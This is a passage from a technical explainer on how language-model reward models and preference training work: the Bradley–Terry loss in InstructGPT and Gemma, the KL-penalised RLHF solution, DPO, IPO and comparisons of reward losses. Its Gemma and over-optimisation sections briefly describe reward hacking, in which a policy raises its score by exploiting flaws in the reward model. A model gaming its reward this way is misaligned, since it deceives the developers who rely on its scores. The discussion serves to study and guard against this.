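loss for one prompt = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × Σ log σ(r_higher − r_lower)

where the sum runs over every pair, and r_higher is the score of the answer that the labeller ranked higher. Dividing by the number of pairs gives each prompt the same weight, so a pair from a ranking of nine counts for a sixth as much as a pair from a ranking of four. Grouping the pairs saved computing time and, according to Ouyang and colleagues, greatly improved accuracy on the validation set. They still trained for only one pass over the data, because further passes quickly made the predictions worse.

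The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. It had a layer that produced a single number in place of the final layer that normally predicts the next word. The researchers used this one reward model to train policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable, and policy training would have needed much more compute. The last step before policy training was to shift the reward's zero point, as described earlier.

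Ouyang and colleagues describe the difference between two answers' scores as the log odds that a labeller will prefer one to the other, and they credit the loss to Stiennon and colleagues. They never use the name Bradley–Terry or cite Bradley and Terry's work, and they report no experiment with a different preference loss. They do note that comparisons may not be the most efficient form of feedback and that labellers could edit the answers or write criticisms instead.

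### How accurate the scores were

The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To test the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the judgements of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the four training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the fifth group with 69.6% accuracy.

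Disagreement between labellers limits how accurate any reward model can be, so modest figures like these do not necessarily mean a poor model. If we ignore ties and assume that labellers are divided in the same proportion on every pair, an agreement rate of about 73% means that 84% of them favour one answer, because two randomly chosen labellers agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. A perfect reward model would always choose the majority's favourite and be right 84% of the time. If labellers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy is only 73%, because any model would be right just half the time on the evenly split pairs. The actual limit lies between these two figures, so the reward model may have been close to perfect or may have had more than ten percentage points left to gain. It is hard to tell which, because most pairs had only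 one label.

Labellers preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. InstructGPT differed from GPT-3 in its supervised fine-tuning, reward model and policy training, so these results show that the whole recipe worked but not how much the Bradley–Terry loss contributed. Measuring that contribution would require a second system trained on the same rankings with a different loss.

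### How each comparison moves the scores

As in the earlier example, each judgement pushes on the score gap with a strength of one minus the predicted probability of the judge's choice. This strength is 1 − σ(z), where z is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The table gives it for several gaps, which are negative when the reward model had scored the rejected answer higher. The last column shows the push under Christiano and colleagues' assumption that judges choose at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9σ(z) + 0.05.

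| Gap before the judgement | Predicted probability of the choice, Bradley–Terry | Push, Bradley–Terry | Push with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.11 |
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

At a gap of 5, the push is about one seventieth of what it was at zero. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the network scores closely or predicts wrongly. The push never reaches zero, though, so a network that sees the same pair repeatedly will keep widening the gap. This helps explain why extra passes over the data did harm.

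The first and last rows show the effect of a labelling mistake. Under the plain formula, one accidental click that contradicts a gap of 5 has as much influence on training as about 148 correct judgements at the same gap. When the formula assumes that some answers are random, the click has as much influence as 17. In effect, the adjusted formula gives a very surprising judgement little weight, as a probable mistake. The loss formulas in the three later papers omit this protection, and neither Ziegler and colleagues nor Ouyang and colleagues explain why.

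In the weighted-sum model described earlier, the score gap depends only on how the two answers' features differ. The model therefore needs pairs in which one answer is more polite than the other to learn that people like politeness.

With a full ranking, the total push on an answer's score is the number of pairs it won minus the number the reward model predicted it would win, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose a labeller ranks four answers, which form six pairs, and the reward model gives all four the same score. The model then predicts that each answer will win 1.5 of its three comparisons. The top answer won all three, so the push on its score is 1.5/6, or 0.25 upwards. The second won two, so its push is about 0.08 upwards. The third gets about 0.08 downwards and the fourth 0.25 downwards.

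### Splitting a ranking into pairs

InstructGPT's loss treats the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine as though a labeller had judged each of them separately. A more direct approach is to calculate the probability of the whole ranking. The Plackett–Luce model does this by repeating Luce's rule: the labeller picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For four answers ranked A, B, C, D, the probability is

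P(A, B, C, D) = p_A / (p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D) × p_B / (p_B + p_C + p_D) × p_C / (p_C + p_D)

The first fraction alone is the formula that Ziegler and colleagues used for picking the best of four.

If the strengths are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the three fractions are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.67, and the ranking has a probability of 0.133. Multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the six pairs gives only 0.091. The product is lower because six separate judgements can come out in 64 ways, and only 24 of these form a consistent ranking. The other 40 contain a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The pairwise calculation assigns some probability to these circles, although a labeller who ranks the answers can never produce one.

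Splitting the ranking into pairs still leads to the right scores with enough data. In the earlier alarm clock example, ranking the answers in the order their clocks ring produces the Plackett–Luce model. Whether A's clock rings before B's doesn't depend on the other clocks, so any two answers in the ranking follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The pairwise loss therefore uses the correct probability for each pair, and its only error is treating the pairs as independent.

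Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that both methods converge on the true scores as the number of rankings grows. For both, the error is at most a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the number of features in the reward model and n is the number of rankings. Four times as many rankings would roughly halve this bound. The full-ranking method is more efficient, because its estimates vary less from one large dataset to another. Zhu and colleagues assume that labellers rank answers according to the Plackett–Luce model, and that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. InstructGPT's training adjusted the features as well, so the theorem applies to a simplified version of it.

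Ouyang and colleagues already had a pairwise loss from the earlier summarisation work, and rankings were a quick way to produce pairs for it. They don't discuss using the full-ranking formula instead. That formula needs the same nine scores, so the amount of computation doesn't explain why OpenAI used pairs.

Splitting rankings into pairs has one advantage in that it assumes less about how people rank. The Plackett–Luce formula describes a labeller who works from the top down. A labeller might instead work from the bottom up, setting aside the worst answer first, with each answer's probability of being chosen inversely proportional to its strength. With the same four strengths, the ranking A, B, C, D then has a probability of 0.127 instead of 0.133. The Bradley–Terry probability for every pair is unchanged, so the pairwise loss is correct for both labellers, while the full-ranking formula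 is correct only for the first. The difference is small in this example, and nobody knows which description fits InstructGPT's contractors better.

Zhu and colleagues describe the InstructGPT method as splitting rankings into pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry–Luce model, another name for the Bradley–Terry model. Ouyang and colleagues use the same formula but don't name it.

### Google's statement about Gemma and Gemini

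*Gemma* (2024), Google DeepMind's technical report on the first Gemma models, is more explicit about the preference model but gives much less detail about everything else. It says that people compared pairs of answers and that the Gemma Team "trained a reward function under the Bradley-Terry model". It then cites Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper and adds "similarly to Gemini".

The sentence shows that Google used the Bradley–Terry model for Gemma, but it is weaker evidence about Gemini, Google's main family of models. "Similarly" most naturally means that Gemini's reward model used the same formula, but it could also refer to collecting pairs from human raters, or to the whole procedure. Under any of these readings, the sentence can only describe the versions of Gemini that existed when the Gemma Team wrote the report.

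The team gives no reason for choosing the formula. In its account of RLHF, the team says that the preference data were entirely in English and that it trained the policy with a new reinforcement learning algorithm. The account does not include the number of comparisons, the size of the reward model, the instructions to raters, how ties were handled, or any test of another preference model.

How ties are counted can noticeably change the scores. When the Gemma Team asked people to compare the larger Gemma model with a rival from Mistral on safety prompts, Gemma won 51.5% of the comparisons, lost 24.6% and tied in 23.9%. The team counted each tie as half a win, which gives Gemma a win rate of 63.5% and a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.55. Dropping the ties, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they trained their reward model, would give 67.7% and a gap of 0.74. Dropping ties makes preferences look stronger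 than they are because it removes the cases in which people had no preference. The same arithmetic applies when people compare two answers rather than two systems.

According to the report, the Gemma team also used large language models to judge answers, alongside the Bradley–Terry reward model. To choose the data for supervised fine-tuning, the team had a large language model compare answers from different versions of Gemma, guided by written rubrics and statements of principle. During RLHF, the Bradley–Terry model supplied the reward, and the team used a highly capable model as an automatic rater to adjust the training settings and guard against reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model without giving better answers.

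### Disclosed practice and current practice

The evidence for what each company does is uneven. Ouyang and colleagues published the loss, the amount of data and the training settings, so anyone can confirm that InstructGPT used the Bradley–Terry formula, even though they don't name it. The Gemma Team named it but gave almost no detail. The only evidence for Gemini is a three-word comparison in a report about a different family of models.

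These documents date from 2022 and 2024, so they can't show how OpenAI or Google train their reward models now. Lambert's 2026 textbook supports the broader claim that most preference training still relies on Bradley–Terry, but that could be true even if a particular company had switched to another method.

Such guesses are riskier now that developers also use other kinds of reward. A developer may reward a model for passing a program's checks in mathematics, for meeting a written rubric in a medical answer and for scoring well with a preference reward model in casual conversation. A company's use of the first two doesn't show whether it still uses the third, or which formula it fits to the comparisons. Even a company that still trains a Bradley–Terry reward model might give it so little weight that the choice of formula hardly affects the final system. To settle the question for a current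 model, the developer would have to publish the loss, the form of the judgements and the share of training that depends on them.

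## What reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation do with the scores

After fitting the reward model, developers use its scores to change how often the language model gives each answer. This step can make the model give an answer almost every time, even if only a modest majority of judges preferred it. The usual training objective has an exact solution, so the effect is easy to calculate.

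### Reward minus a KL penalty

Take a single prompt, and let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y. The reference model, usually the language model after supervised fine-tuning, gives the same answer with probability π_ref(y). Policy training looks for the policy that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where both sums run over every possible answer. The first sum is the policy's average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the two move apart. The positive number β sets the price of moving away. The best policy is

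π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, include a short proof. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this for r(y) in the objective gives β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximises the objective.

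The arbitrary zero point of Bradley–Terry scores doesn't affect the policy, because adding 10 to every score for a prompt multiplies the numerator and denominator of the solution by the same amount. The scale of the scores does matter, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

### From an 80% majority to near certainty

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and 80% of judges prefer the first. The odds are 4 to 1, so the Bradley–Terry score gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. The policy's odds of giving the first answer are then

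e^(ln 4 / β) = 4^(1/β)

With β = 1 the odds are 4 to 1, so the policy gives the first answer 80% of the time. With β = 0.1 the odds rise to 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one. The table shows the same calculation for smaller majorities.

| Judges who prefer the first answer | Policy, β = 1 | Policy, β = 0.5 | Policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 59.9% | 88.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
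| 80% | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9999% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the judges' split. Smaller values exaggerate it, and 0.1 is a common setting. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) uses it as the default for DPO, which is explained below. At 0.1, the minority's answer almost disappears, even if those 20% of judges hold a stable and reasonable view. A later section discusses this problem.

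The reference model offers limited protection. If it gives the second answer 1,000 times as often as the first, a policy with β = 1 gives the first answer only 0.4% of the time. With β = 0.1, the million-to-one factor outweighs the thousand-to-one starting point, so the policy gives the first answer 99.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning only approximates the exact solution, so a real policy may stop well short of these figures.

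### The order of the scores and their size

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. The developer draws n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Suppose the model can give only two answers, each equally likely. The better-scoring one fails to appear in n draws with probability 1/2^n, so best-of-4 returns it about 94% of the time and best-of-20 about 99.9999% of the time.

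With an 80% majority, best-of-20 sampling and KL-penalised training with β = 0.1 both return the favourite 99.9999% of the time. With a 55% majority, KL-penalised training returns it only 88% of the time, while best-of-20 still returns it 99.9999% of the time. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 10.

If three equally likely answers score 0, 1 and 2, KL-penalised training with β = 1 makes the model give the top answer 67% of the time. If the top score rises to 10, that share becomes 99.98%. Best-of-4 sampling returns the top answer 80% of the time in both cases. Best-of-n sampling therefore only needs a reward model that puts answers in the right order, which is one reason some researchers train for correct order alone. KL-penalised training also needs the gaps between scores to be right. Doubling β corrects scores that are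 all twice as large as they should be, but no choice of β corrects gaps that are too large in some places and too small in others.

A Bradley–Terry gap measures how consistently judges agree, so it is likely to be an unreliable measure of how much better one answer is than another. In the earlier example of the misspelt essay, if 99% of judges prefer the copy without the spelling mistake, the gap is 4.6, more than three times the gap for an important difference that divides judges 80 to 20. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object that using these gaps rewards tiny gains in agreement near 100% as much as large ones near 50%.

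### How DPO removes the reward model

The exact solution also made it possible to skip the reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues start from the rearranged equation above, which expresses an answer's score through the probabilities of the best policy and the reference model, plus β log Z. The obstacle is Z, which sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word pieces, there are about 10^470 different answers that are 100 pieces long. No computer can add them up. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both answers because they respond to the same prompt. Subtracting one score from the other gives

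r(y_1) − r(y_2) = β log(π*(y_1) / π_ref(y_1)) − β log(π*(y_2) / π_ref(y_2))

The two copies of β log Z have cancelled. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) )

A developer can now train the policy directly on preference pairs. Each pair requires only four probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model, and each takes one forward pass to calculate. The quantity β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward, replaces the reward model's score.

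Suppose that training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. Their ratio grows by a factor of 4, so with β = 0.1 the gap in implicit reward is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. This gives a predicted preference for the chosen answer of only 53%. To predict 80%, the policy has to change the ratio by a factor of 4^10, about a million, the same as before.

As in training a reward model, each pair gets the most weight when the prediction is wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, training could cause the language model to degenerate.

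### How an easy derivation strengthened the default

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than reinforcement learning did, and it matched or improved the quality of summaries and conversational replies. It also needed little tuning and did not require generating new answers during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

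This gave developers a new reason to use the Bradley–Terry formula, based on computation rather than human psychology. Thurstone's formula also depends only on the difference between two scores, so replacing the logistic curve σ with Φ would remove Z too, but Bradley–Terry was the model already in use.

Many later methods changed how answers are scored but kept the logistic function σ. SimPO, for example, drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, while ORPO uses a score based on the odds of generating an answer. Both still apply the negative logarithm of σ to the difference between two answers' scores. This formula was first used to fit reward models, but it also became a common way to train policies without one.

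DPO shares the Bradley–Terry model's restrictions. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy whenever a best-fitting set of finite scores exists, even if people's choices don't follow the formula. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the formula can get wrong. For any three answers, it adds up the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The Bradley–Terry model requires a total of zero, but the earlier example with preferences of 80%, 70% and 82% gives 0.72. The paper then averages the square of this total over many triples. Its bounds on DPO's loss include a term for this misfit that a larger network cannot remove.

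Wills and colleagues also point out that DPO's loss depends only on relative probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 10% each, and the trained policy gives the preferred one 5% and the rejected one 1%. The preferred answer is now five times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen. But both answers have become less likely, and the 14 percentage points they lost have gone to answers outside this comparison. In RLHF, the policy generates such answers during training and the reward model scores them, which gives the developer a chance to correct the problem if the scores are accurate.

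### When every judge agrees

A unanimous preference for the first of two answers causes a different problem because, as explained earlier, no finite gap fits it best. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show how this affects the policy. As the gap r_1 − r_2 grows without limit, so does e^((r_1 − r_2)/β) for any β. The best policy therefore never gives the second answer, and the KL penalty has no effect on the outcome.

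The labels for a pair can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, three randomly chosen judges will all pick it about 51% of the time. Most preference datasets have only one judgement per pair, so every pair looks unanimous on its own. Similar pairs with opposite labels can still limit the gaps because one network computes all the probabilities, but this depends on whether the data contain such pairs.

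Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less in practice because reward models don't fit their data perfectly. When a reward model's training is stopped early, its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty still has some effect. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, was trained for only a single pass. DPO has no separate reward model to protect it this way, although its users can also stop training early.

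The paper demonstrates the problem using three possible answers and one judgement on each pair: A over B, B over C and A over C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave A almost all the probability for every value of β the researchers tried. Their alternative method stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

### IPO's limited target

The alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the Bradley–Terry score with an answer's Borda count, its average probability of winning against other answers. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues take this average over the answers that the data-collecting policy produces, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as one half. The best policy becomes

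π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(B(y)/β) / Z

where B(y) is the Borda count and Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since B(y) lies between 0 and 1, even a unanimous preference has a limited effect. With two equally common answers, unanimity gives Borda counts of 0.75 and 0.25, while an 80% majority gives 0.65 and 0.35. The table compares the resulting policies when the reference model gives both answers equally often.

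| Judges who prefer the first answer | Bradley–Terry, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | Bradley–Terry, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 57.4% | 99.9999% | 95.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 62.2% | 100% | 99.3% |

Comparing the methods at equal β understates how strongly IPO can favour one response, because its scores cover a smaller range. With β = 0.02, IPO would also give the response that 80% of judges prefer more than 99.9999% of the time. Under IPO, a developer can always keep the policy closer to the reference model by raising β, but the policy will not necessarily reflect the judges' split.

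To train on preference pairs, IPO uses a squared error:

loss = ( log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1, IPO pushes the gap towards 5, whether it is currently smaller or larger. DPO always pushes to widen a pair's gap, but the push weakens as the gap grows. If 80% of the labels favour the first answer, IPO's target is +5 for those labels and −5 for the rest. The best compromise is the average over all the labels, 3, which corresponds to the 95.3% in the table.

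IPO does not assume a logistic relationship between scores and choices, but it still sums up each answer in one number. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the Borda count puts the answers in the same order as the Bradley–Terry scores. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that when the policy generates the answers during training, IPO's solution is instead the equilibrium of a game between policies, which a later section explains.

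### Tests of DPO and IPO on language models

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small artificial problems, but Xu and colleagues later checked the prediction on language models. They tracked the margin, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy is to give the preferred answer than the rejected one. In their main experiment, DPO's margin reached 1,540 after 2,000 training steps, while IPO's fluctuated around its target of 5. On three other datasets, DPO's margins ranged from 160 to 465 and IPO's from about 0 to 8.5. The contrast also appeared in six other models from five families.

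Xu and colleagues then flipped some of the labels so that they no longer appeared unanimous. DPO's margin fell from 1,041 with clean labels to 114 with 5% flipped, 97 with 10% and 64 with 20%. The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the margin stops growing when labels disagree, but it predicts less accurately where the margin stops. Flipping 20% of unanimous labels creates an 80% majority, for which the formula gives an implicit reward gap of ln 4 and a margin of ln 4 / 0.1, or about 14. The measured margin was more than four times as large, and the researchers had to fit a correction factor, which they attribute to training many pairs in one network.

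Limiting the margin did not produce better answers in these experiments. The first three rows of the table show scores from Xu and colleagues on IFEval, a benchmark that measures instruction-following without a human or AI judge. The last row comes from *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o to compare summaries by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reference summaries.

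| Test | Settings | Before preference training | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, DeepSeek-R1 8B | Default | 63.1% | 65.1% | 64.2% |
| IFEval, Qwen3.5 9B | Default | 59.8% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
| IFEval, Ministral 3 8B | Default | 70.3% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Summaries preferred, Llama 3.2 3B | Tuned | 35.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% |

IPO also trailed DPO by 2 to 10 percentage points in all six of Xu and colleagues' tests of preference accuracy. They used each method's default settings, so a poorly suited β may partly explain IPO's lower scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues instead tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for every method. With 500 summaries, the 0.2-point difference they found between DPO and IPO is far too small to show which is better. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, IPO scored highest of eight methods on one general benchmark after adjusting for answer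 length, but SimPO scored highest on another.

The larger difference in Gorbatovski and colleagues' results was between methods that compare two answers and methods that raise or lower each answer's score separately. The comparing methods, including DPO and IPO, did better on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The researchers suggest that the other methods waste training on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't affect their order. This evidence suggests that training on score differences matters more than whether the loss is logistic or squared.

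Label smoothing also remedies unanimity, and it keeps the logistic curve. Its loss assumes that a small share of labels are wrong, which makes the best gap finite. This resembles the 10% allowance for random answers in Christiano and colleagues' early work. Xu and colleagues added 5% smoothing to SimPO and raised its average IFEval score on all three models, by 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 points, though the smallest gain was within the noise. A smoothed version of DPO scored about a point lower than plain DPO on average. An unlimited gap is a flaw in the theory, but these results don't show that removing it reliably improves a language model.

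### A language model as its own reward model

DPO's implicit reward can score answers, as a separate reward model does. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, using the same starting models, data and Bradley–Terry loss. The only difference was how the score was calculated: the separate reward model used the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and the implicit reward used the probabilities of the answer's words.

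In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed, which they labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly. Razin and colleagues explain that raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another with the same meaning, because only one word can fill each place in the answer.

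Such a small artificial dataset exaggerates the effect. With a large general dataset and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the explicit reward models still tended to do better on ordinary test answers, paraphrases and translations. When the test moved from general conversation to mathematics or code, the implicit models did about as well or better. The researchers also ruled out that implicit models fail because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. On a puzzle about finding a route through a network, the implicit models recognised correct solutions 99.3% of the time but could not produce any.

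*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, reports a similar result. The implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B, a model trained with DPO, averaged 55.4, compared with 61.9 for the explicit reward model InternLM2-7B and 70.0 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. These models had different training data, so the gap could have several causes. Razin and colleagues' experiment is better evidence. It used the same loss for the implicit and explicit reward models, so its result shows a weakness in how DPO computes scores and is not evidence against the Bradley–Terry formula.

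### Over-optimising an imperfect score

A policy can also earn higher scores while its answers get worse. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write that a policy's score typically keeps rising as it moves away from the reference model, while the true quality of its answers rises at first and then falls.

Part of the cause is selection, which affects any imperfect score. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of a high-scoring answer's lead over the average is error, but choosing that answer still improves quality here. Quality starts to fall when the policy can keep raising its score by exploiting a flaw, such as a bonus for length that continues after extra text stops being useful.

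A flaw in the labels would remain under a different preference formula. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers preferred copied summaries, so a Thurstone model would also have learned to reward copying, and copied summaries would have had high Borda counts. The Bradley–Terry model can worsen the damage by turning near-unanimous agreement into very large score gaps. If 99% of judges prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers, a policy with β = 0.1 favours it by 99^10 to 1 under Bradley–Terry. With IPO and the same β, the odds are about 134 to 1, which still gives the longer answer more than 99% of the probability.

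## Whether other single-score objectives do better

Several research teams have compared the Bradley–Terry loss with other ways of turning preferences or ratings into one score per answer, and their experiments have had different winners. In *Skywork-Reward*, a report on open reward models from the company Skywork AI, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) write that the plain Bradley–Terry loss "consistently outperforms alternative approaches", but its lead over most of the alternatives in their experiment was very small.

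### Eight losses on the same data

Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B on about 80,000 preference pairs, using the plain loss and seven alternatives. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks. Each task consists of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and a reward model passes if it scores the better answer higher. The overall result is the average accuracy in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard (where the choice is closer), Safety and Reasoning.

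In the table, z is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and the researcher sets m, T, γ and t in advance.

| Loss | Formula | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | −log σ(z) | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| With temperature | −log σ(z/T) | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | −(1 − σ(z))^γ log σ(z) | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
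| Focal with penalty | −(1 − 2 max(σ(z) − 0.5, 0))^γ log σ(z) | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − z) | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | (1 − σ(z)^(1−t)) / (1 − t), with t below 0 | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin squared error | (z − m)² | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Separate classification | −log σ(r_chosen) − log(1 − σ(r_rejected)) | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

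Most of the alternatives change how strongly each pair affects training. The focal losses reduce the effect of pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The hinge loss stops widening the gap between the two scores once it reaches m. The squared error moves every gap towards m, shrinking those that are larger, as IPO does when it trains a policy. The tempered loss gives almost no weight to a pair whose label strongly contradicts the scores, so a mislabelled pair does little damage.

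The plain loss has the highest average but doesn't come first in any category. It leads the version with a temperature by 0.1 points, although both losses make the same assumption about preferences. If T is 2, a network can double all its scores and get the same loss as it would with the plain version. The difference must therefore come from how training proceeds, such as the effective size of each step.

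If every task counted equally, 0.1 points would be three tasks out of 2,985, and a score near 94 would have a sampling error of about 0.4 points. The error in the difference between two models is probably smaller, because both were tested on the same tasks. However, training the same model twice can also give different scores, and Liu and colleagues report only one score per loss, with no estimate of this variation. When they retrained the plain version after removing about 5,000 pairs whose prompts might overlap with RewardBench, its score rose from 93.8 to 94.3. That 0.5-point change is at least as large as the plain loss's lead over each of the four next-best losses.

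The choice of data mattered more than the choice among those losses. Gemma 2 27B scored 88.1 when trained on a public mixture of 700,000 pairs, 92.6 when trained on a different collection of 378,000, and 93.8 when trained on the 80,000 pairs that the researchers selected from the second collection.

People supplied only 17% of the labels in the final dataset. GPT-4 supplied another 10%, and the remaining 73% came from ArmoRM, an existing reward model that scored five answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer was labeled as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The experiment therefore mostly tests how well each loss reproduces another reward model's ranking of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The data selection may also have favored the Bradley–Terry default, because the team kept adversarial safety pairs only if an earlier version of its own reward model had ranked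 them correctly.

Separate classification, which labels each answer as good or bad on its own, trails the plain loss in the table by 6.2 points, a gap far too large to be noise. About five of those points come from the Chat category, while in Safety it has the best score. This may be because a classifier can often judge a refusal without seeing the alternative. In ordinary conversation, an answer that loses to an excellent one may be better than an answer that beats a poor one, so the labels conflict. Liu and colleagues leave the reasons for their results to future research.

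### Classifiers and order consistency

Sun and colleagues tested the same kind of classifier and found that it generally beat the Bradley–Terry loss. Since best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, they require only what they call order consistency. For any two answers with different true scores r, the learned scores s must satisfy

(s(y_1) − s(y_2)) × (r(y_1) − r(y_2)) > 0

The Bradley–Terry loss aims for more than this, because it also tries to get the probability of each preference right.

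The classifier's training data treats each preference pair as two examples, a winner and a loser. The classifier is trained to predict from an answer's text whether the answer won, and the predicted log odds of winning are the answer's score. This is close to estimating the answer's Borda count, since it ignores which opponent the answer faced. Any standard classification method works, including decision trees, which don't fit easily into the Bradley–Terry set-up.

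The classifier can rank answers correctly and still get the gaps between their scores wrong. Suppose a prompt has only two answers and 80% of judges prefer the first. The classifier scores each answer by its log odds of winning, which are ln 4, or 1.39, for the first and −1.39 for the second. The gap is 2.77, twice the Bradley–Terry gap. Best-of-n sampling would choose the same answer with either method. But if the reference model gave both answers equally often, training with a KL penalty and β = 1 would make the policy give the first answer 94% of the time, instead of the 80% that Bradley–Terry scores would produce.

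Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the labels will usually get the true order right, but the proof requires agreement with more than 85% of the labels. InstructGPT's reward model agreed with about 70% of new labellers' choices, so the guarantee doesn't cover typical human data.

Their experiments consisted of more than 12,000 runs. Six language models wrote answers to prompts from two public datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. In place of human judges, the researchers used an existing reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The better answer was chosen with probability σ(k × gap), where gap is the true difference in score and k controls the simulated annotator's skill. The researchers varied k so that between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. They trained reward models on these labels, used each one to pick the best of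 500 new answers, and measured how much the true score improved.

Classifiers did better than Bradley–Terry models in most settings, though the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With 40,000 labels, the classifiers' performance fell less as labeling errors became more common. When k was 1, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

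The simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with all the true scores multiplied by k. The classifiers' advantage must therefore come from how the methods behave with limited data and particular training settings, not from the formula misdescribing the choices. Sun and colleagues used the same configuration for every neural network and did not tune it for each method.

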